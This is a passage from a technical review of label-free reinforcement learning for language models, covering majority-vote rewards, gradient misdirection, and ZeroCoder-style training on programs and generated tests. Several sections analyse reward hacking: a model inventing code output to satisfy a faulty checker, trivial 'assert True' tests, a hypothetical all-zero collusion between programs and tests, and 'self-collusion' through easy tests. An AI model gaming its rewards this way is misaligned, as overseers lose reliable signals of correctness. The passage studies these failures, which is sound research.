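Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold step that the vote fails to deliver. Misdirection, R_⊥, is the length of the sideways part relative to the gold update. Together they determine the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

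$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}},G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}}$$

A toy example in two dimensions shows how wrong votes can affect the update. It has four questions, each with a gold gradient of one unit east, so the gold update is four units east. The vote is right on two questions and wrong on the other two, where its gradient is the gold gradient plus an error.

| Errors on the two wrong votes | Vote's update | β | R_⊥ | Cosine |
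|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit north, one unit south | 4 east | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both one unit north | 4 east, 2 north | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Both 1.5 units west | 1 east | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 3 units west | 2 west | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Half of the votes are wrong in every row, but the update can be perfect or completely reversed. Larger batches help when the errors are unrelated. If 50 errors in a batch of 100 questions point north or south at random, the size of their sum is about √50 ≈ 7, compared with a gold update of 100, so R_⊥ is about 0.07. With 10,000 questions, it is about 0.007. If every error points north, R_⊥ is 0.5 at both batch sizes.

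Real gradients have millions of dimensions and are only weakly aligned, so errors fade more slowly than this. For a batch of B questions, of which a fraction ε have a wrong majority, Wilson and colleagues derive

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of one question's error and one question's gold gradient. The coherence of the errors, ρ_e, is the average alignment between the errors of two questions, and ρ_g is the same average for gold gradients. If ρ_e is zero and ρ_g is positive, misdirection approaches zero as the batch grows, no matter how many votes are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, misdirection levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

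The table applies the formula assuming that half of the votes are wrong, errors have the same length as gold gradients, and ρ_g = 0.008, close to the 0.0079 measured on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Questions in the batch | R_⊥ if ρ_e = 0 | R_⊥ if ρ_e = 0.008 | R_⊥ if ρ_e = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1.17 |

The formula doesn't cover shrinkage of the expected update, which a larger batch may not reduce. If a faulty checker flips each gold reward at random with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the gold update. *Checking the Checkers* gives the general form, in which the factor is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Random errors in fewer than half the rewards therefore slow learning but don't change the expected direction of the update.

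### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues computed a gradient for each response and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. They could then weight the same stored gradients by any reward and compare the resulting updates. Cosines computed from the compressed gradients were within 0.004 of the exact values.

Two updates from small batches differ by chance even under the same reward, so a raw cosine understates how well two rewards agree. To correct for this, the researchers split the questions into random halves and measured the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other. They then divided it by the geometric mean of two other cosines, one between the two halves' gold updates and one between their vote updates. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine across halves was 0.834 between vote and gold updates, 0.842 between two gold updates, and 0.831 between two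 vote updates. The corrected cosine is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997.

| Model | Questions | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.999 | 0.965 to 1.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.998 | 0.968 to 1.027 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.996 | 0.929 to 1.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 1.007 | 0.944 to 1.079 |

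All five values are 1 within error, though the Llama intervals also allow an angle of about 20 degrees. According to the abstract, a vote update matches a gold update no worse than another independent gold update would. This holds within error for two of the five models. The vote update matched slightly less well for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.399 against 0.438 for the latter), and slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B.

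A corrected cosine of 1 describes the average update over many batches. On single batches with Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an uncorrected cosine of 0.93 before training and 0.97 at step 20.

They also compared the vote's errors with a reward assigned at random, whose gradients have no common direction. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between two questions' errors never exceeded 0.0006 at the three checkpoints measured, about the same as for the random reward. The summed error grew with the square root of the batch size, while the summed gold gradient grew almost in proportion to the batch size.

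The gap between the effects of random errors and errors that follow one rule widens as errors become more common. With 30 percent of gold rewards flipped at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. When a similar share was flipped by a length rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the corrected cosine fell to −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from the gold direction. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5 percent of the same responses.

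Coherence alone doesn't determine the damage. The errors of an off-the-shelf reward model were slightly more coherent than those of the length rule, but the model's corrected cosine was still 0.98. Much of its error probably lay along the gold direction, where error changes the update's length but not its direction.

### What wrong votes contribute

The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because the gold gradient is zero for those questions. This removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 and the vote's update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update.

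By the Pythagorean theorem, the part of the vote's update along the gold direction grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the length of the gold update. When all 16 responses are correct, the vote is unanimous and produces no update, so every rewarded solution on the restored questions must have been wrong. Wrong votes alone therefore added more than a third of the gold update's length in the gold direction.

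The paper doesn't identify what the model learns from these wrong solutions. The model may plausibly learn to give a readable answer. A third of its responses lacked one at the start of training, and those responses received no reward, whether the vote was right or wrong.

Training can also correct the majority vote on questions the model was not trained on, which a tabular policy could not do. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer among 64 samples from the base model was wrong for 66. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, or 20 percent. Resampling alone would change about 7 percent. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

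### Why gold-reward training still ends ahead

Although the updates from majority-vote and gold rewards agree at each step, the trained models differ. On all of MATH-500 at step 20, the accuracy of a 64-response vote had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 percent with gold rewards. Single-response accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Majority-vote rewards therefore produced about 90 percent of the gold-reward gain in single-response accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the 64-response vote. Most of this difference would not appear in a benchmark score based on single responses.

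Wilson and colleagues say that gold's advantage at step 10 is smaller than the variation between random seeds, but their table suggests otherwise. On the hardest problems, the 64-response vote was right 58.5 and 59.5 percent of the time in the two gold runs and 54.5 and 53.7 percent in the two majority-vote runs. There are only two runs per reward, but the average gap between the rewards is about five times the difference between runs with the same reward.

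Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, finds that ordinary GRPO, too, removes almost no errors beyond those that a lower sampling temperature or a majority vote would remove, and that it strengthens the most frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. This would help explain why votes and gold rewards produce similar gains in single responses. It fits less well with the ten-point rise in voting accuracy that gold rewards produced in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

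One reason for the gap may be that errors persist from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the vote's errors at two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues conclude that something other than the misdirection at each step causes the gap, but they don't identify it.

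The votes also have to be current. When the step-20 responses were relabelled with the frozen base model's majority answers, 33 percent of the labels were right, against 35 percent for fresh votes. Yet the frozen model's labels produced only 63 percent of the gold step, compared with 98 percent for fresh votes. This seems to conflict with the finding by Shafayat and colleagues that fixed labels worked about as well and made training more stable, but a stronger update early on may not lead to a better model after hundreds of steps.

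The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one Qwen model, without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Token entropy rose sharply after step 15, and the paper doesn't analyse that stage. Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run didn't peak until steps 400 to 600, so the measurements are weak evidence about the gradients that lead to collapse into one answer.

### What could make the errors line up

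Errors would share a direction if one template answer won the vote on many questions, because each of those updates would make that answer more likely everywhere. A shared misreading could have the same effect. If a model routinely ignores the word "distinct" in counting problems, the wrong votes on those problems would all reinforce the habit. Both cases are inferences from the formula, though Wilson and colleagues also expect gold rewards to help most where many questions share a misconception.

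Experiments with faulty checkers suggest that errors which look harmless at the start of training can become shared and coherent once the model learns to produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect checker. When it was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Random errors only delayed learning. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

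The measurements also do not predict which models will improve despite wrong votes. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error that majority voting produces. With up to 30 percent of labels replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70 percent replaced, but Llama models got worse at 50 percent and above. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also got worse at maths when trained on majority votes, although its corrected cosine before training was 0.996, meaning that its update initially pointed in almost the same direction as the gold-label update.

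*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. The experiments supporting that claim flipped rewards at random, whereas practical checkers follow fixed rules and so can repeat the same errors. Random flips are also a poor model of majority voting if its errors recur.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes for 600 steps, always with 32 questions per step, and varied the size of the training set. Runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. This is the opposite of what the account above suggests, since very small training sets should be risky when the same wrong votes return at every pass. Wilson and colleagues name repeated prompts as a case where errors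 could accumulate.

He and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the majority answer among 64 samples from the untrained model was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They suggest that training on a small set causes local overfitting, which leaves the model's general behaviour intact. In support, they found that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point when trained on 512 questions as on 32.

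Another explanation is that errors on a small set of questions push the model in a similar direction, but only briefly, because the updates stop once its sampled answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues conjectured something similar about their 30 AIME questions. On a larger set, errors that share even a slight direction have more steps to add up. Measuring the alignment of errors throughout a run that collapses, and throughout a stable run on 32 questions, would test this.

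## Training on code with agreement between programs and generated tests

Nearly all the training runs described so far used problems with a short final answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended agreement-based training to programs in *ZeroCoder*. They trained one model to write both programs and tests, and in the basic version of their system every reward comes from running the programs on the tests.

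### One model in two roles

At each step, ZeroCoder gives the model programming problems and asks it to write either a program or assert statements that would check one. Fan and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt, run every program on every test, and record the results in a passing matrix. A selector uses the matrix to pick a consensus set of programs. Programs in the set get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as it does for votes on answers.

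The prompt for generating tests contains the problem statement but none of the sampled programs. Training steps alternate between updating the model on writing programs and updating it on writing tests. If both updates happened in the same step, the second would use responses sampled before the first changed the model.

Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on problems from the training half of APPS. Each run lasted 150 steps with 32 problems per step.

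### What each selector assumes

ZeroCoder accepts any selector, and Fan and colleagues compared three. One is CodeT, which scores a group of programs by its size and the number of tests it passes. Another, MaxPass, picks the programs that pass the most tests, regardless of group size. In the earlier example, three correct programs pass six tests and five wrong ones pass four. MaxPass picks the correct programs, while CodeT picks the wrong ones if its score is the plain product of group size and tests passed (20 against 18).

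MaxPass needs reasonably good tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how good. They make the same assumptions as the probability model behind B4. A test is right with probability p_u, and a wrong program passes a right test with probability p₀₁ and a wrong test with probability p₀₀. As the number of tests grows, a correct program becomes certain to pass more of them than a given wrong program if and only if

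$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}>0$$

The first term is the chance that a test favours the correct program, and the second is the chance that it favours the wrong one. With the values that Chen and colleagues used in their B4 simulations (30 percent of tests right, p₀₁ = 0.4 and p₀₀ = 0.1), μ is 0.11. MaxPass therefore works given enough tests, even though most of them are wrong. Eight tests are too few for it to work well, because a correct program then beats a given wrong one only about 60 percent of the time, ties 25 percent of the time and loses 15 percent of the time.

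If the wrong programs and the wrong tests share one misreading of the problem, the wrong programs pass nearly all of the wrong tests (p₀₀ is close to 1) and almost none of the right ones (p₀₁ is close to 0). Then μ is positive only when more than half of the tests are right.

The third selector is B4, the probability-based rule described earlier. Its choice depends on β₀, which encodes the assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and α_xy, which favours larger consensus sets. These settings act like observations collected in advance, so a β₀ of 10,000 has roughly the effect of having already seen 10,000 wrong programs fail wrong tests, whereas the matrix for one problem has only 64 entries. Fan and colleagues tried B4(4,3) and B4(5,3), where the numbers appear to be powers of ten for β₀ and α_xy.

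### Rewarding tests that catch something

ZeroCoder has no trusted solution to check the tests against, so it picks one program at random from the consensus set and treats it as correct. A test gets a reward of 1 if this program passes it. On its own, this reward would favour useless tests such as "assert True", which passes whatever the program does.

Fan and colleagues therefore added a second term based on mutants, which are copies of the chosen program with one small deliberate change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A good test should fail on most of them. The third term is a penalty of 1 for tests that don't run. The total is

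$$r_{\text{test}}=r_{\text{agree}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{mutants}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

Here r_mutants is the fraction of mutants that fail the test. The weight λ rises smoothly from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, because Fan and colleagues wanted the model to learn to write valid tests first and more discriminating ones later.

| Test | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "assert True" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
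| Chosen program passes, 40% of mutants fail | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chosen program fails, and so do all mutants | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The last row shows a gap in the published formula. By the end of training, a test that expects an absurd output, and so fails on the program and every mutant, would earn more than a valid test that catches fewer than a third of the mutants. The evaluation almost certainly gives such tests no credit. Before training, only 17.5 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's tests on LiveCodeBench were correct, and its mutation score there was 3.0 percent. That score would have been much higher if wrong tests got credit for rejecting every mutant. The training reward may include the same safeguard.

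In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a test-writing model with a reward that could be adjusted to favor valid tests or difficult ones. When they rewarded only validity, the model settled on trivial tests. The programs then earned higher rewards, but the program-writing model learned little from them.

Mutants don't protect against a misreading shared by the programs and the tests. Suppose CodeT's plain product picks the five wrong programs in the earlier example, which add up the whole list. The six right tests then fail on the chosen program and don't earn the first reward term, while the four wrong tests do. On that term alone, GRPO gives each wrong test an advantage of +1.22 and each right test −0.82. The mutants are altered copies of a program that adds up the whole list, so a test that expects the total catches them easily. Training would make the misreading more common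 in both the programs and the tests, whereas training with a vote on answers can shift only the answers.

### Which problems the filter keeps

Before training, the model writes programs and tests for all 5,000 problems, and ZeroCoder keeps only the problems whose passing matrix, which records which programs pass which tests, has a rank of at least 2. The rank, or number of linearly independent rows, is 0 if no program passes any test and 1 if every program that passes at least one test passes the same tests. The problems that remain are therefore those where at least two programs pass different sets of tests, with each passing at least one.

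| Minimum rank | Problems kept, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problems kept, Qwen3-4B | Problems kept, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2,283 | 2,546 | 2,615 |
| 2 (used in training) | 1,377 | 990 | 1,396 |
| 4 | 217 | 279 | 428 |

(The paper's text swaps the figures 990 and 1,396.)

On about half of the problems, none of a given model's programs passed any test. Some of these problems were probably too hard. On others, the formats of the programs and tests may not have matched, since many APPS problems ask for a program that reads standard input, and such a program may have no function for an assert statement to call.

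The filter saves computation, since the model learns nothing from GRPO when every program gets the same reward. Fan and colleagues report that performance rose and then fell as they raised the minimum rank, and that filtered training always beat unfiltered training. They attribute the decline at rank 4 to the small number of problems left.

Rank measures variety, not correctness, so the example with five wrong programs and three correct ones, which has rank 2, would pass the filter. The filter also drops some problems the model could learn from. If five programs pass every test and three crash, the matrix has rank 1, even though the rewards would separate working programs from broken ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that rank only approximates how useful a problem's rewards will be.

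### Results without labels

Fan and colleagues report code scores as the average pass@1 over six sets of problems: LiveCodeBench, MBPP, three difficulty levels of APPS, and problems from the contest site CodeForces. Each score uses one greedy response per problem. The test score averages the accuracy and mutation score of the generated tests on LiveCodeBench and MBPP. The table gives both scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with and without ten labelled problems.

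| Training | Code, no labels | Tests, no labels | Code, ten labelled | Tests, ten labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 43.6 | | |
| Must pass fixed tests from the untrained model | 31.1 | 44.7 | | |
| Must pass fresh tests, no training in test writing | 32.9 | 44.8 | | |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1 | 50.6 | 36.1 | 53.5 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 | 51.8 |
| ZeroCoder with B4(4,3) | 39.8 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 51.1 |
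| ZeroCoder with B4(5,3) | 36.3 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| ZeroCoder with DyB4 | | | 42.2 | 54.1 |

(For B4(4,3) with labels, the paper prints a test score of 48.6, but the four figures behind it average 51.1.)

B4(4,3) gave the best result without labels, scoring 5.1 points (14.5 percent) above the untrained model on code and 6.8 points (15.6 percent) above it on tests. All four selectors improved both scores, but their average gain on code was only 2.2 points. A developer without labels could not have known to pick B4(4,3).

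Some of the differences between selectors are probably due to chance. Changing one B4 setting from 4 to 5 lowered the score by 3.5 points, and giving B4(4,3) ten labelled problems lowered it by 2.7. The easiest and hardest APPS sets have just 60 problems each, and each set counts for a sixth of the average, so solving one more problem in either raises the average by 0.3 points.

CodeT was more consistent across models. Without labels, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's code score from 18.0 to 20.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 30.4 to 34.6. Each score was the best or joint best for that model.

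The higher test score hides a drop in test accuracy. With B4(4,3), the 7-billion-parameter model's tests caught 20.1 percent of mutants on LiveCodeBench, up from 6.2 percent, but their accuracy fell from 84.4 to 75.2 percent. With B4(5,3), accuracy fell to 68.4 percent. Only CodeT raised both figures. The drop matters because a test that distinguishes programs well but expects the wrong output will mislead the selector.

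Fan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 58.2 percent across three models in test writing without labels, but nearly all of it comes from the smallest model, whose score rose from 17.6 to about 45. Qwen3-4B hardly improved, from 49.8 to 50.3 at best. Much of the small model's gain may have come from learning a usable format. Its accuracy at writing tests on LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5 to 46.1 percent even when it was trained only to write programs that passed fixed tests, with no reward for test writing.

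Fan and colleagues argue that the two simpler methods in the table failed because the model never learned to write better tests. But these methods also lack a selector, such as CodeT, to choose among programs. They reward a program only if it passes every test, so a single wrong test makes every correct program fail. If each of five independent tests were right 84 percent of the time, all five would be right only 42 percent of the time. A run that used CodeT without training the test writer would show how much that training contributes.

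### Selector drift

A selector's assumptions may hold for the untrained model but fail later in training, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. The earlier example, extended to a hypothetical later stage, shows how this can happen.

| Stage | Correct programs and tests they pass | Wrong programs and tests they pass | MaxPass picks | CodeT's plain product picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 programs, 6 tests | 5 programs, 4 tests | Correct (6 to 4) | Wrong (20 to 18) |
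| Later | 5 programs, 4 tests | 3 programs, 6 tests | Wrong (6 to 4) | Correct (20 to 18) |

In this example the programs improve while the tests get worse, just as test accuracy fell with three of the four selectors. A team that chose MaxPass because it worked well at the start would have the wrong selector by the end.

Training can also undermine B4's central assumption, reflected in its default settings, that wrong programs very rarely pass wrong tests. ZeroCoder rewards tests that a consensus program passes, so when that program is wrong, the reward favours wrong tests that wrong programs pass. Chen and colleagues found such passes to be rare on HumanEval, but the models they measured had not been trained this way.

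To measure drift, Fan and colleagues sampled 300 training problems and checked the selected programs at each checkpoint against the official tests. They define the noise rate as the fraction of selected programs that fail. For the fixed selectors, the noise rate fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on, even though a model that writes more correct programs should make selection easier.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to fixed assumptions that no longer match the model. But training on wrong selections would have the same effect, because it makes the selected mistakes more common, just as training on the majority vote does with wrong answers. Recalibration can correct outdated assumptions but does little about reinforced mistakes. Running B4 with many settings on a late checkpoint could distinguish the two causes. If B4 chooses poorly with every setting, the programs and tests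 share mistakes that recalibration can't correct.

### Recalibrating with ten labelled problems

DyB4 (Dynamic B4) adjusts B4's two settings, β₀ and α_xy, during training. Before each step, the current model writes programs and tests for ten problems that have reference tests. B4 then chooses a program for each problem under each of 80 combinations, with β₀ between 1 and 10⁹ and α_xy between 1 and 10⁷. DyB4 keeps the combination whose chosen programs pass the reference tests most often and uses it to assign rewards on all the unlabelled problems in that step.

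Ten problems give a coarse measurement because only eleven scores are possible, from zero to ten, so at least eight of the 80 combinations must share a score. Fan and colleagues nevertheless found that ten labelled problems worked about as well as 50 or 100. Calibration took 2 percent of each step's time.

DyB4 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's code score from 34.7 to 42.2 and its test score from 43.6 to 54.1. The abstract reports these as relative gains of 21.6 and 24.3 percent. The largest improvements on code came on APPS, from 60.0 to 75.0 percent on introductory problems and from 23.3 to 32.8 percent on interview-level ones. On MBPP, where the model already scored 83.6 percent, it gained 1.3 points.

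The fixed selectors in this comparison also trained on the ten labelled problems, with gold rewards, but this didn't help them. Their average code score on the 7-billion-parameter model was 36.4 with the labels and 36.9 without. DyB4's advantage therefore seems to come from calibration. DyB4 beat the best fixed selector on all three models, by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.0 on Qwen3-4B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its noise rate also stayed lower throughout training.

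With ten labels, ZeroCoder is no longer label-free, though ten is very few compared with the roughly 1,000 to 1,400 problems in each training set. The paper's other two main comparisons both use the ten-label version.

| Model | Score | Untrained | DyB4 without the mutant reward | DyB4 | Reference solutions and tests for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Code | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
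| | Tests | 17.6 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| | Tests | 49.8 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code | 34.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| | Tests | 43.6 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 55.0 |

Without the mutant reward, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 of its 7.5 points of improvement on code. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model then writes trivial tests, which do little to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. The effect was smaller on the other two models, but each lost about half or more of its gain on code.

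DyB4 came within about a point of training on reference solutions and tests, and on Qwen3-4B it finished slightly ahead. This supports the claim that ten labelled problems can replace a fully labelled training set in a short run. Fan and colleagues make the broader claim that it shows effective learning without ground-truth supervision. Without any labels, the four fixed selectors recovered on average about 46 percent of the gain from full labels on code, with individual results ranging from 5 to 84 percent.

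The method also takes longer than voting on answers, which adds almost no time to ordinary training. A ZeroCoder step with DyB4 took 574 seconds, including 273 for running programs on tests, 205 for creating and running mutants, and 53 for updating the model. More processors would shorten the first two, since each problem can run separately.

### Methods that keep some known answers

Several similar systems sound label-free but use trusted solutions or tests. CURE, a training method from Wang et al. (2025), also has one model write both programs and tests and runs them against each other. Wang et al. correctly describe it as working without ground-truth code, but each training problem comes with ground-truth tests. CURE rewards each program by the number of ground-truth tests it passes, and uses the same tests to decide which programs count as correct when it rewards the generated tests.

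CURE uses labels of which programs are correct to reward generated tests. If every correct program passes a test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. In the earlier example, with three correct and five wrong programs, a test that all the correct programs pass and four of the wrong ones fail earns 4. "assert True" earns 0, and a test built on the shared misreading earns −5. Under ZeroCoder, which doesn't use these labels, that last test could earn one of the highest rewards in the group.

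Code-A1 uses two separate models, one rewarded for writing programs that pass tests and the other for writing valid tests that programs fail. To check validity, the system runs every generated test against a reference solution and replaces any wrong expected output with the solution's output. Each of the 9,688 training problems therefore needs a correct reference solution.

Wang and colleagues compare Code-A1 with a self-play baseline in which one model writes both the programs and the tests, and sees only the problem description when it writes tests. This baseline is similar to ZeroCoder's setup. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

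| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Untrained | Self-play | Human-annotated tests | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 55.88 | 56.23 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 64.67 | 65.14 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.39 | 70.37 | 70.72 |

Self-play achieved 93, 89 and 101 percent of the gain from human-annotated tests, far more than ZeroCoder achieved without labels. It is unclear from the main description of the baseline whether its tests were also checked against reference solutions, so these figures are not clear evidence for training without labels.

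Another result suggests that checking the tests matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on fixed tests written by an untrained copy of itself, its score rose from 51.21 to 55.40. Fewer than one in five of that model's tests were right on a separate benchmark, so the researchers probably corrected or removed the wrong ones before training. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the tests were not checked, training on fixed tests from the untrained model lowered the code scores of all three models.

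The Code-A1 paper argues that a model that writes both programs and tests should never see the program it is testing, because it could write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them, which the paper calls self-collusion. Hiding the program prevents this but makes the tests more generic. Hiding it from Code-A1's separate test writer lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 56.95 to 55.00, below the self-play score. Seeing the program therefore seems to matter more than having two models, although it is only safe when the models are separate.

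In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base the reward on trusted tests rather than agreement, although the paper's title mentions self-training. The model writes 64 programs for each problem, and the researchers run the problem's own tests to find out which are correct. They then train the model to rank groups of four programs. The reward is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong program, that the model puts in the right order. Because the labels come from the tests, the model can't reinforce its own consensus.

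One of their findings may still help explain ZeroCoder's gain on code. Training Qwen3-30B-Thinking only to rank programs raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems it solved in one attempt from 65.4 to 68.5 percent, although the reward never depended on writing a program. If learning to test programs also makes a model better at writing them, some of ZeroCoder's gain could come directly from the training in test writing instead of from better rewards for programs.

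### Agreement as a small bonus

Agreement can also be one part of a larger reward. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use twelve largely unfamiliar software libraries. Most of the reward depends on how far a program gets when it runs. A program gets 0.3 if it stops with an error, 0.7 if it returns the right type of output, and 1.0 if it passes automatically generated tests. These tests come from the library's own type annotations and source code, so the model's misreading of a task can't affect them.

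In the last of three training phases, Kadam adds an agreement term equal to 0.1 times the share of the 16 sampled programs that produce the same output as the program being scored. This term is too small to outweigh the 0.3-point difference between the rewards for returning the right type and for passing the tests, so it mainly determines which program scores higher when the other rewards are equal.

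The agreement term's small weight limits its influence less than it appears to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 programs pass the tests and earn the same quality reward, but 12 return one output and four return another. The agreement term gives each of the 12 a reward of 0.075 and each of the four 0.025. If nothing else differs, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as under a full majority-vote reward.

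Kadam says that the agreement term reduces the problem of programs that run but give wrong results. No experiment isolates the term, so the paper offers no evidence about whether agreement on outputs helped or hurt. Replacing the reward with a pass-or-fail signal lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 34.2 percent, but this removed the graded steps and the quality bonus along with the agreement term. Another comparison kept the reward schedule fixed and changed the training method, with accuracy of 55.4 percent for simpler training and 61.4 percent for Option-GRPO.

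Its audit found that 91.2 percent of the programs that passed the generated tests also matched the output of a reference solution. The figure was 95.4 percent for tasks that need a single library call and 76.6 percent for tasks that need a complete program. On the harder tasks, where Kadam used the agreement term, many wrong programs passed even tests that don't reflect the model's misunderstandings.

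### Whether running the code makes agreement more trustworthy

Running programs makes agreement better at exposing careless errors, but not at exposing misunderstandings. A broken program usually crashes, and a vote on the text of a program's final answer has no comparable way to detect that. Two wrong programs are also less likely to match by chance on several inputs than two wrong answers are to match on one number. Fan and colleagues give an example. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program to group repeated items in a list, but it crashed when it tried to extend a group. After training with CodeT, the model wrote a working program that also handled an empty list, and its tests included that case.

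Programs that share a misreading of the problem can run without errors and pass tests that expect the same wrong result, as in the earlier example. The tests then add agreement but no independent evidence that the programs are correct. ZeroCoder also trains the test writer on programs that may be wrong, which could strengthen the misreading in both the program writer and the test writer.

As with collapse into one answer, a model could write programs that always return 0 and tests that always expect 0. Every program would pass every test, so the programs would receive full rewards. A mutant that returned 1 would fail the tests, so the tests would receive full rewards too. The mutant term rules out "assert True" but not this solution. The reported scores give no sign that any of the models moved towards it, and it might be difficult to learn when the problems require many different kinds of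 output.

The runs were also short. They stopped at step 150, long before the step at which accuracy began to fall in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, and perhaps only half of their steps trained the model to write programs. The stable gains are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a longer run, and the rising noise rates of some fixed selectors are a reason for concern.

No experiment compares voting on answers with agreement between programs and tests on the same problems. The nearest comparison is how much of the gain from training with gold rewards each recovers. Wilson and colleagues calculated that voting on maths answers recovered an average of 81 percent across four settings, against about 46 percent for ZeroCoder's fixed selectors on code. The tasks, models and lengths of training differ, so the gap may not reflect the rewards themselves. DyB4 recovered between 86 and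 108 percent, but it used ten problems whose correct behaviour was already known.

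## Repairs that use only the model's own samples

A majority vote uses only the final answer of each rollout, but the rollouts also show how certain the model was of each token and how similar the solutions are. Several teams have used this information to change how the votes count, without adding an answer key.

The useful measure of such a repair is its gain over training on plain votes. Gains over the untrained model look larger, but the starting scores depend heavily on who ran the evaluation. For untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports 6.7 percent, Zuo and colleagues report 12.9, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) reports 27.9. After training on plain votes, the same three sources report 41.1, 40.2 and 40.2 percent.

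### Giving every answer a share of the reward

DARE, the method of Du and colleagues, replaces the single winner with a graded reward for every answer:

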